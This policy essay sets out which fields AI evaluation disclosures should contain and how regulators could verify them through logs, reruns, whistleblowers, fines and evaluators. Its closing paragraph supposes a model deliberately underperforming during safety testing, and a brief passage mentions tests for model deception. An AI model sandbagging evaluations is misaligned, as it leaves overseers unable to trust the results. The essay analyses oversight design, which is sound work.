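The seven minimum data fields in a software bill of materials (SBOM) contain identifying information, and none covers whether the software is safe. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration deliberately left known vulnerabilities out of the minimum list. The components of a given version stay the same while researchers keep finding new flaws in them, so a reader can check an old SBOM against a current list of flaws. AI disclosure could separate fixed facts from changing interpretations in the same way. The version tested and the number of attempts are fixed once a test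 is over, but the developer's interpretation of the score may change within months.

The best idea in the document is its rule for "known unknowns". If an SBOM lists nothing underneath a component, its author has to make clear whether the component has no parts of its own or the author hasn't checked. Readers should assume that a list is incomplete unless the author says otherwise. This goes further than banning blank fields. Applied to AI, it would mean that if a developer lists five evaluations without stating that these are all the ones it ran, readers should assume that it ran others.

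The agency also asked readers to tolerate honest mistakes, but not deliberate concealment, while companies learned to produce SBOMs. The same approach seems sensible for the first year or two of any new form.

In August 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed adding four fields to the existing seven for a software bill of materials (SBOM): a cryptographic hash of the component, its licence, the tool that generated the data, and the stage at which the tool did so. The last two matter because different tools can produce different data for the same software. In 2024 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute collected more than 200 SBOMs for the same nine pieces of software and found large differences between them, even in the number of components listed. A clearly named field can still be filled in differently if people produce the data in different ways.

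In 2025 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision for an SBOM for AI. Two widely used SBOM formats already have room for models. CycloneDX added a model card in 2023, and SPDX added sections on AI and datasets in 2024. CycloneDX's model card has separate entries for the type of performance measure, its value, the group of data it covers, and the upper and lower bounds of its confidence interval. A developer could already use most of the card to publish scores that software can compare, though it has no dedicated entry for the number of attempts.

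## How can a regulator tell whether the fields are true?

A regulator can find empty fields with software and catch many false ones by rerunning tests or reading the developer's logs. Fields that are accurate but leave out bad results are much harder to catch. The regulator needs a complete list of the tests the developer ran, and someone with enough access to check it. American state laws ban false statements about catastrophic risk, but their fines alone are too small to deter a large company.

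Take an invented developer that runs a 100-question virology test on three versions of a model. They score 48%, 56% and 61%. The company treats 55% as its danger threshold, and it releases the version that scored 61%. Its report could then go wrong in four ways:

- Empty: the developer leaves the result blank.
- False: it gives 48% as the released version's score.
- Selective: it correctly reports that an earlier version scored 48%, and doesn't mention the other two.
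- Irrelevant: it reports only that the released version scored 90% on a school biology exam, which is true but has little to do with weapons.

| Check | Empty | False | Selective | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for blanks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Regulator reruns the test | No | If the error is large | No | No |
| Developer's test logs | No | Yes | Yes, if the logs are complete | No |
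| Whistleblowers | Rarely needed | Yes | Yes, if the law protects them | Sometimes |
| Outside evaluators | Partly | Yes | Only with access to records | Yes |

Fines and signed statements aren't in the table because they don't detect anything. They only raise the cost of being caught.

### Three gaps in disclosure policy

Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in disclosure policy, each of which overlooks a gap. One is the specification gap, between what a policy aims to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. This gap produces irrelevant fields. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. A person who wants to know whether their own name is in the data would need to search it, and no current policy requires developers to allow that.

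The enforcement gap arises when a duty exists on paper but companies aren't made to carry it out accurately. The impact gap remains even when the disclosures are sufficient and true, because readers may not understand them, buyers may have no better product to switch to, and companies may learn to give answers that comply but don't help. After American law made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be punished for over-reporting it than for omitting it. An AI developer could similarly write "may pose biological risk" in every model's disclosure, and nobody could prove it wrong.

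Food labels provide evidence on enforcement. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped using random sampling to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labelling. Consumers can't sue under federal law, though competitors can, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola drink. Some of this record looks worse than it was, because vitamins break down in storage, so a label can be wrong without anyone having lied, and the FDA usually sends warnings before it goes to court. But even with approved laboratory methods and expert staff, the agency relied on companies to ensure that most labels were accurate.

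The paper is about training data, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to evaluations. An outsider who has only the finished model can hardly ever prove what it was trained on, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. An evaluation score is easier to check because the regulator can run the test again. But the regulator can't use the model to find out how many attempts were made, how many hours testers spent or which results they left out, so the paper's pessimistic conclusions do seem to apply to those fields. They also apply directly to the field on overlap between test questions and training data, which Shen and colleagues discuss and consider hard to verify.

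### Bans on false statements

California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its own framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Illinois's bill uses much the same wording. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and SB 53 also has a good-faith exemption. New York's amended RAISE Act keeps such a ban too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

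In California and Illinois, these bans cover only statements about catastrophic risk. They wouldn't apply to a developer that inflates its model's score on a coding benchmark, so a state would have to use ordinary consumer protection law.

The word "misleading" might cover some selective reports. In the example, a prosecutor could argue that publishing 48% alone misled readers about the released model. The company would answer that it named the version correctly and that the law required only a summary. A ban on omissions would make the prosecutor's case easier. New York's original act, as the National Law Review described it before the amendment, covered knowing "omissions" as well as false statements in required documents. An Illinois bill, separate from the one that became law, would make it a violation "to omit a material fact" in a certification to the attorney general.

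### What is a fine worth?

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general |
| California, AB 2013 | $2,500 per violation, under general competition law | No agency named; probably the attorney general |
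| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The California figure comes from the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which ties the fine to the severity of the violation and applies it only to large frontier developers. The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York both reduced their fines to these amounts. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and Morrison Foerster reports that New York's maximum had been $10 million and then $30 million.

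Whether such a fine deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is

chance of detection × fine.

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual turnover finds an alarming test result shortly before a launch. Reporting it honestly would delay the launch by a month and cost $50 million in profit. The developer thinks a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered.

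| Law | Fine if caught | Expected penalty | Expected penalty as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | 0.6% |
| EU | $600 million | $60 million | 120% |

Better detection could change the company's decision in the EU, where lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection passes about 8%. Unless a court counted dozens of separate violations, California's fine would not deter even a company certain of being caught, since it would pay $1 million to gain $50 million.

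A company caught lying loses more than the fine. If it also lost $1 billion in business and lawsuits, lying would stop being profitable in California once the chance of detection reached about 5%. The state laws therefore depend heavily on publicity and on claims under other laws, such as the consumer protection claims that California's attorney general has brought against OpenAI. Detection is worth funding in California too, but mainly because of how customers, investors and courts respond.

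Illinois has one daily fine, of $1,000, which it can charge a large developer for failing to file its ownership statement or to correct false information in it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A daily fine suits any field that the developer can correct at once, such as a version identifier, but Illinois uses it for addresses and owners.

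### Signatures and whistleblowers

In an officer's attestation, a named executive certifies that the fields are true. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of American listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. None of the three state frontier laws requires an executive to personally certify the transparency report, though Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit.

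Signing the report gives an officer a strong reason to ask the testing team questions before release, although a signature won't uncover a lie. The wording matters, because an officer who knows very little can truthfully sign "This report is accurate to the best of my knowledge." A better attestation would have the officer confirm that the named version is the one tested, that the list of evaluations is complete, and that the head of testing has confirmed both in writing.

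The head of testing may also be the person most likely to know that a field is false. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a protected employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the act, so a tester can report one without showing that anyone is in danger. A selective summary may not break it. If it doesn't, the tester in the virology example would have to risk a career on the argument that leaving out the 61% created a catastrophic danger.

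Whistleblowers are entitled to monthly updates on the company's investigation, and staff who manage these risks must get a yearly notice of their rights, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). But the legislature dropped protection for contractors, who do some of the testing. Company culture can also undermine a good policy. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a ranking of nine developers by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, gave Meta's whistleblowing policy a reasonable score but found that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

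### Logs, reruns and resident examiners

Rerunning a test exposes large misstatements but not small ones. If a model's true score is 60%, chance alone can move its result on a 100-question test by about ten points either way. A developer that reported 40% would therefore have to explain the gap, while chance could account for a reported 55%.

The regulator can rerun a random sample of the reported evaluations. Suppose a report has 30 entries, three of them false. Checking five at random gives a 43% chance of picking at least one false entry, and checking ten gives 72%. The developer can't know which entries the regulator will choose, so even a modest sample makes every false entry risky.

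A regulator can use logs to check what it can't check by rerunning tests. Testing software can record the time, model version, settings and result of each run, so keeping these records should cost little. The EU's Code requires developers to keep a description of their evaluations for ten years, and Illinois requires them to keep the unredacted audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but neither document is the raw log. With the log, a regulator could pick a random week and check every test run that week against the developer's published list. A dishonest company could falsify its logs, but several employees would have to help or ignore it.

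*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Another paper by the group proposes permanent government examiners for each leading developer. It gives the example of an evaluation that used to take six weeks and suddenly takes two. The developer might fill in every field truthfully and the score might be right, but an examiner who has watched the company for two years would ask what changed. Few other checks would catch a test that had become a formality. The drawback is that examiners may come to see things the company's way.

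### Tests that readers never hear about

A developer can mislead a regulator with accurate scores by running several tests and reporting only the most reassuring result. Suppose a model would correctly answer 60% of all possible questions on a dangerous subject, and its developer's limit is 55%. On a single test of 100 questions, the model has about a 13% chance of scoring below the limit by luck. If the developer runs five such tests with fresh questions, it has about a 50% chance of getting at least one score below the limit.

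Reporting only the best-scoring of several versions also inflates the score. If ten versions would each average 60%, the best of their ten scores on a 100-question test will average between 67% and 68%. A reader who sees only that score will overestimate the model by more than seven points on average.

This has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Meta advertised the ranking of an experimental variant tuned for conversation, which differed from the model that people could download. Developers could keep their other variants' scores private. An exact version field would have shown the mismatch, but not the other 26 variants.

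Developers want low scores on some safety tests, such as tests of weapons knowledge, and can easily get them by testing less thoroughly. Leaderboards for skills such as coding don't have this problem because developers want high scores on them. A company could run one thorough safety test and one careless one, then publish the careless one with every field filled in correctly.

The simplest remedy is a field listing every evaluation the developer ran. Leaving out the 61% would then be a lie, which a regulator can address with bans, logs or whistleblowers.

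The hard part is deciding which test results developers must disclose, because engineers test a model automatically throughout training. Running 50 benchmarks on 200 saved versions would produce 10,000 results, and the few that matter would be hard to find in a full list. A workable rule might cover every test completed on the released version or on any version the company seriously considered releasing, plus any test used in the decision to release. The developer could report just the number of other tests. It should also list tests that it started and abandoned, since it could otherwise avoid disclosing bad results by stopping those tests early.

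A complete list also gives companies a reason not to test, because a cautious lawyer would rather not have results that must be made public and might later appear in court. This is the best objection to the field, and a reason to pair it with a list of risks that the developer must address, even if only by writing "not tested".

Registering tests in advance, as drug companies do with trials, is in theory the stronger remedy. The developer would file its tests, versions, numbers of attempts and danger thresholds before running the tests. It could still run ordinary benchmarks privately first, but if it registered twelve tests it would have to account for all twelve, and it couldn't quietly raise a threshold from 55% to 65% afterwards.

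Registration works much better when someone else controls the test. A trial with a hundred human participants takes weeks and involves too many people to keep secret. A private benchmark held by an outside organisation can't be run without that organisation's help, so the organisation's records show how many times the developer asked to run it. A regulator could reasonably require registration for these two kinds of evaluation and rely on the complete list for the rest. A developer worried about revealing its plans could file them confidentially and have them published when the model is released.

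### Who checks the evaluators?

According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), evaluators "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". So the developer often chooses the evaluator, grants the access and sometimes pays the bill. Illinois's audit rules address part of this problem. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor gets the unredacted versions of published documents.

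AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses similar issues for evaluators who test the models themselves. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes how it applies the five main requirements.

| Requirement | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests versions close to the released one, asks for versions without safeguards, and reports publicly if it thinks its access was inadequate |
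| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses its funding and accepts none that depends on the results |
| Freedom of analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls its own write-up |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes its settings, results and the versions it could use |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property |

Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". When SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. That statement would be a good field for any report with redactions, since readers mostly want to know whether the removed information would change their minds.

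SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in ways that help against selective reporting. It publishes its own report or statement beside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so the developer doesn't control the only account of the results. It also keeps some questions that it never shares. If a model scores 75% on the shared questions and 55% on the unshared ones, the developer probably trained on the shared set, regardless of what it reported in its overlap field.

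These are SecureBio's descriptions of its own conduct, and AEF-1 has no legal force. A regulator could give AEF-1 some legal force by accepting outside evaluations only from organisations that follow it or similar rules.

Evaluators are also the main defence against irrelevant fields, because someone has to judge whether a test is relevant to the danger. No check will settle every case. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers. A regulator can require a developer to disclose the tests it used to look for deception, but shouldn't require it to state as fact that its model would never deceive users.

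### "Trust but verify" with few verifiers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, brought the phrase "trust but verify" into California's policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) develops the idea into advice on carrying out SB 53. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, and government bodies have the power to check the companies' claims.

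The report's main recommendations are for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also predicts that early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years.

The reasoning is sound, but SB 53 has so far relied much more on trust than on verification, because it requires no outside audit. An earlier draft required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

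That date reflects the main objection to all these checks, which is that too few people can do them. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies have few AI experts, if any. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes a related complaint that the audits and comparable transparency reports in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rest on "unstated prerequisites". Brundage and many co-authors (2026) find that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Checking can also be expensive. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the research group METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services, which OpenAI supplied free, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

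Governments have begun to build the capacity to check disclosures. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California must certify the verifiers by January 2028, the month audits begin in Illinois. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June. A regulator could fund outside investigations from a levy like New York's charge on large developers, so that evaluators don't have to accept free services from the company they are investigating.

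Few people will train as auditors until a law requires someone to hire them, so waiting for enough auditors before requiring audits would prolong the shortage. A fixed start date a year or two ahead, as in Illinois, seems better than 2030.

An AI regulator would have far fewer claims to check than American food regulators, who face hundreds of thousands of label claims. If ten large developers each released five models a year and reported 30 evaluations for each model, there would be 1,500 entries a year, and the regulator could check 5% of them by examining 75. Some evaluations would take an afternoon to repeat, but others, such as trials with human participants, would take months, and for those the regulator would have to rely on reading the records.

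## What would a workable minimum set contain?

Eight facts about a test would let readers interpret most scores: the version tested, the purpose of the test, its questions and scoring, the tools and safeguards in use, the number of attempts, the score with its margin of error, a comparison, and who ran the test. None of five published lists requires all eight. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, comes closest with seven. The two lists based on law, from the EU and California, both leave out the exact version tested, the number of questions, the number of attempts and the margin of error.

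### Five lists compared

"Required" means something different in each column. For the EU, it covers what developers of models with systemic risk must report, mostly to the AI Office, if they have signed the Code of Practice. For SB 53, it covers what large developers must publish. For NIST's default model profile, it covers what a document needs to conform. For STREAM, "required" means that a developer earns no credit without the information, and "recommended" means that it needs the information only for full credit. *Evaluation Cards* doesn't oblige evaluators to fill in anything, so its column shows which entries are mandatory in the underlying data formats. "Partly" means that a list requires only a looser version of the field.

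| Field | EU | SB 53 | NIST | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version tested | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Required | Partly |
| Purpose of the test | Required | Partly | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Number of questions used | Absent | Absent | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Format and scoring | Required | Absent | Recommended | Required | Required |
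| Sample question | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Optional |
| Elicitation | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Optional |
| Safeguards active | Partly | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Attempts per question | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Optional |
| Score | Required | Partly | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Uncertainty | Absent | Absent | Optional | Required | Optional |
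| Comparison point | Required | Absent | Absent | Required, or a reason for having none | Required |
| Who ran the test | Required | Partly | Optional | Absent | Required |
| Danger threshold | Partly | Partly | Absent | Recommended | Absent |
| What was withheld | Absent | Partly | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Overlap with training data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tests run but not reported | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

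Some of these marks are judgment calls. For instance, NIST's version identifier refers to the release the document describes, but the developer may have tested an earlier version. The number of questions is optional in the profile because a test's questions count as a dataset, and dataset size is an optional field.

All five lists cover the purpose of a test and its result, though California accepts a summary of both. All except STREAM also cover who ran the test. STREAM requires a developer to describe the people who wrote the answer key and any human graders, but the developer can earn full credit without stating whether its own staff or an outside firm ran the test.

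None of the lists has a separate field for overlap with training data or for tests that the developer ran but didn't report. *Evaluation Cards* comes closest to covering unreported tests. It has a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, but that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in its database.

The lists also conflict over where information should go. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives no credit for facts that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. Amironesei and Dunietz, writing for NIST, recommend linking to a dataset's documentation, where feasible, instead of copying it in full. A developer that links to a benchmark's paper instead of stating the number of questions follows NIST's advice but loses credit under STREAM. It can satisfy both by restating the few numbers that readers need and linking to the rest.

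STREAM and NIST's template conflict less seriously over safeguards. STREAM requires developers to list the safeguards active during the test, while NIST's definition of a model excludes output filters. But NIST's template allows extra fields, so a developer could add one for safeguards and still conform.

Missing answers are a harder problem. Under STREAM, a developer loses credit for omitting a required fact unless the fact is sensitive and an independent party vouches for it. The *Evaluation Cards* website treats an absent field as "a claim not made" rather than an error. That makes sense for a database built from other people's documents, but it would be a poor rule for a regulator because developers could avoid any awkward question by not answering.

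### Two shorter formats

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card that summarises one model's results. It is separate from the similarly named *Evaluation Cards* project. The card lists the languages and the types of input and output tested. Each result has a row with the ability, benchmark, metric, score and prompting method (for example, whether the model saw worked examples first). Safety results, external risk assessments and footnotes appear below these rows.

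The card has no column for the number of questions, the margin of error, human scores or active safeguards. Dhar and colleagues wanted cards to be easy to write, read and find, so they suggest linking to separate documents for benchmark details. They also didn't want the format to force developers to run tests that need a lot of computation. These are decent reasons for leaving out human scores, which can be expensive to collect, but they only weakly support leaving out the number of questions, which would take one narrow column.

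Dhar and colleagues tried the format on published results, including those for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Six of that model's 11 capability results have "N.A" for the metric, and every safety cell contains "N.A". Readers can't tell whether Alibaba ran no safety tests or ran some and didn't publish the results. The proposal also has a useful element beyond the card itself, since developers would name a team to answer challenges to their claims, provide a form for submitting those challenges, and publish deadlines for responding. SB 53 requires only a way to contact the developer.

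*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes documenting the test instead of the model. Its questionnaire, written at Meta, has 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, about who made a test, what it measures, where its data came from, how the scoring works and how reliable it is. Many model reports can link to the same completed questionnaire. The one for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, includes a warning that an estimated 5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. A developer that reports an ImageNet score could link to that warning instead of writing its own.

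The factsheet leaves out everything about individual runs, including the model's version, safeguards and score, because Bordes and colleagues expect the model report to cover them. This division is sensible for a public benchmark that dozens of companies use, but it saves no work for a private test that only one company runs. Private tests also need the most explanation, because readers can't look them up.

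The factsheet also groups tests by size, and the smallest group is anything under 1,000 samples. A test with 33 questions and one with 900 would both be "small", although at the same score the first has a margin of error about five times as wide. The sheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, avoids this problem by also giving the exact number, 80.

A developer could use both formats together and still not disclose which safeguards were active or how far chance could have moved its score.

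### A test for including a field

Anyone drafting a short list needs a way to decide what to leave out. One possible test has four questions:

- Would a missing value change a reader's decision?
- Can every developer use the same definition?
- Is the answer cheap to supply?
- Can someone check it?

McCaslin and colleagues set similar goals before drafting STREAM. They removed items that weren't clearly useful to outside reviewers, and tried not to demand much more work than a rigorous test already takes. They also avoided asking for hazardous details, though a regulator could collect these and leave them out of the public version.

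**Number of attempts.** This field passes, but it needs two entries, one for the number of attempts and one for how the developer combined their results. "Ten attempts" could mean that the developer counted a task as solved if any of ten tries worked, or that it ran the whole test ten times and averaged the scores. The first method can give a much higher score. The engineers who ran the test already have the information for both entries, and a regulator can find it in the test logs.

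**Overlap with training data.** The share of test questions that also appear in the training data could easily change a decision, but this field does badly on the other three questions. One developer might count only identical text as a match, while another also counts close paraphrases. Searching the training data takes work, and a company that built on someone else's model may not have the data at all. Outsiders can rarely check the answer. A narrower field does better: "Did you check for overlap, and if so, how?" Every developer can answer that in a line or two, and its records should show whether it made the check, but readers still wouldn't learn how large the overlap was.

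**Probability of catastrophe.** The minimum set should not include a field for the chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, although a reliable figure would matter more to an official than almost anything else in the disclosure. Developers have no shared method for estimating it, so one company's 0.1% and another's 2% might differ only because of their assumptions. A serious estimate would also take a lot of expert time. Nobody could check it afterwards, because a model would most likely cause no catastrophe whether its true risk was 0.1% or 2%.

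Someone who cares mainly about the first question might still want the estimate. The EU's Code requires something similar, though it lets companies express risk in words. For a minimum set, it seems better to require the test result that would have stopped the release and the name of the person who approved it.

### A short set of eight fields

The short set below is an illustration, not a recommendation. The last column fills in each field with invented details for the hypothetical test of 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses. As in the earlier single-field example, no cell may be left blank.

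| Field | What the developer enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Identifier; whether it is the released version; any differences | Alder 3, build 0914. Not the released version, which had further training to refuse dangerous requests |
| Purpose | The ability tested and the decision that the result informed | Solving problems in laboratory work with viruses; the decision to release the model |
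| Questions and scoring | Number, format, grading method and treatment of refusals | 100 questions with four choices each; software compared the answers with a key; refusals counted as wrong |
| Tools and safeguards | Everything active during the test; number of refusals | No tools; output filter off; two refusals. Prompt withheld because it shows how to get around refusals |
| Attempts | Number per question and how the developer combined them | One |
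| Score | Result and 95% interval | 60% (50% to 70%) |
| Comparison | Who or what, under what conditions, and the result | 20 biologists, none of them virologists, without reference books: 55% |
| Who ran the test | Own staff or an outside organisation; who paid | The company's own staff |

These eight entries show that the model's lead over the biologists is within the margin of error, that the biologists were working outside their field, and that customers will use a different version.

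Developers are most likely to enter "not applicable" in the comparison field, because recruiting experts is expensive. They could still report an earlier model's score, or the 25% that random guessing would produce on this test.

Buyers comparing many models would probably prefer the short set because they could put the answers side by side in a spreadsheet. Small developers probably would too, because they have few staff to check a long document. A state worried about a First Amendment challenge might also prefer it, since most of the entries are plain facts about what the company did.

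The short set would not show whether the model had seen the questions in training, or what score would have delayed its release. Every entry could be complete and accurate even if the testers spent an afternoon on a test that needed a month. The set also wouldn't reveal a second virology test on which the same model scored 75%, because the developer chooses which tests to report.

### A fuller set for high-risk models

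A regulator could add fields for models that might contribute to large-scale harm, such as those the EU treats as posing systemic risk. This illustration keeps the eight fields and adds ten, of which the first six apply to each test and the last four apply once to each model.

| Added field | Public version | Regulator's version |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Methods used and hours spent | Exact prompts, software and extra training |
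| Other conditions | Whether the developer tested with and without safeguards | Scores from every run under both conditions |
| Samples | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Random questions and answers, as many as the regulator requests |
| Danger threshold | The score that would have delayed release, and when the company set it | The same, with the reasons for choosing it |
| Overlap check | Whether the developer checked, and how | The findings |
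| Outside evaluators | Names, days allowed and type of access | Their full reports |
| List of tests | Every test on the released version or a serious candidate, including abandoned ones | The same list, with all results |
| Risks not tested | The list | Reasons for not testing each one |
| Release decision | Who made it, and how long they had the results | Their reasons, and any notable disagreements |
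| Attestation | An officer's signature | The head of testing's written confirmation |

Some entries that usually take up paragraphs could become checklists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU Code's examples of elicitation as adjusting six things: the computation available during the test, rate limits, scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task), tools, fine-tuning and prompts. A developer could tick the ones it adjusted and give the hours it spent. This wouldn't show how well it did the work, but readers could compare how many of the six methods each company tried.

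Checkboxes would also work for recording what access outside evaluators had. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access under the Code can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the versions with the fewest safeguards. With a box for each, readers could see which evaluators had such access and which had only the ordinary public product.

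For the virology test, the threshold might be the most revealing addition. If the entry read "55%, set before the test", the regulator could ask why the company released the model despite its score.

The fuller set takes much more work. A developer with 30 tests would complete 240 entries under the short set and 424 under the fuller one (14 × 30 + 4). The difference in work is larger than the difference in entries, because writing down the reasons for a release takes much longer than entering a version number.

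Officials who may have to restrict a model would prefer the fuller set, as would outside safety researchers. Large developers that have signed the EU's Code already have to report several of these items, so some might accept a fixed form if it replaced their narrative reports and reduced follow-up questions. They would probably object most to the complete list of tests, which could expose results they would rather not explain. A five-person company would reasonably object to nearly all of the set.

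Even a complete set wouldn't show that the tests were good. A developer could fill in all 18 fields for a multiple-choice exam that has little to do with making a weapon. Testers may also miss an ability that users with better tools discover a month after release. And if the model deliberately underperformed during testing, the developer could report its low scores accurately without knowing they were misleading.
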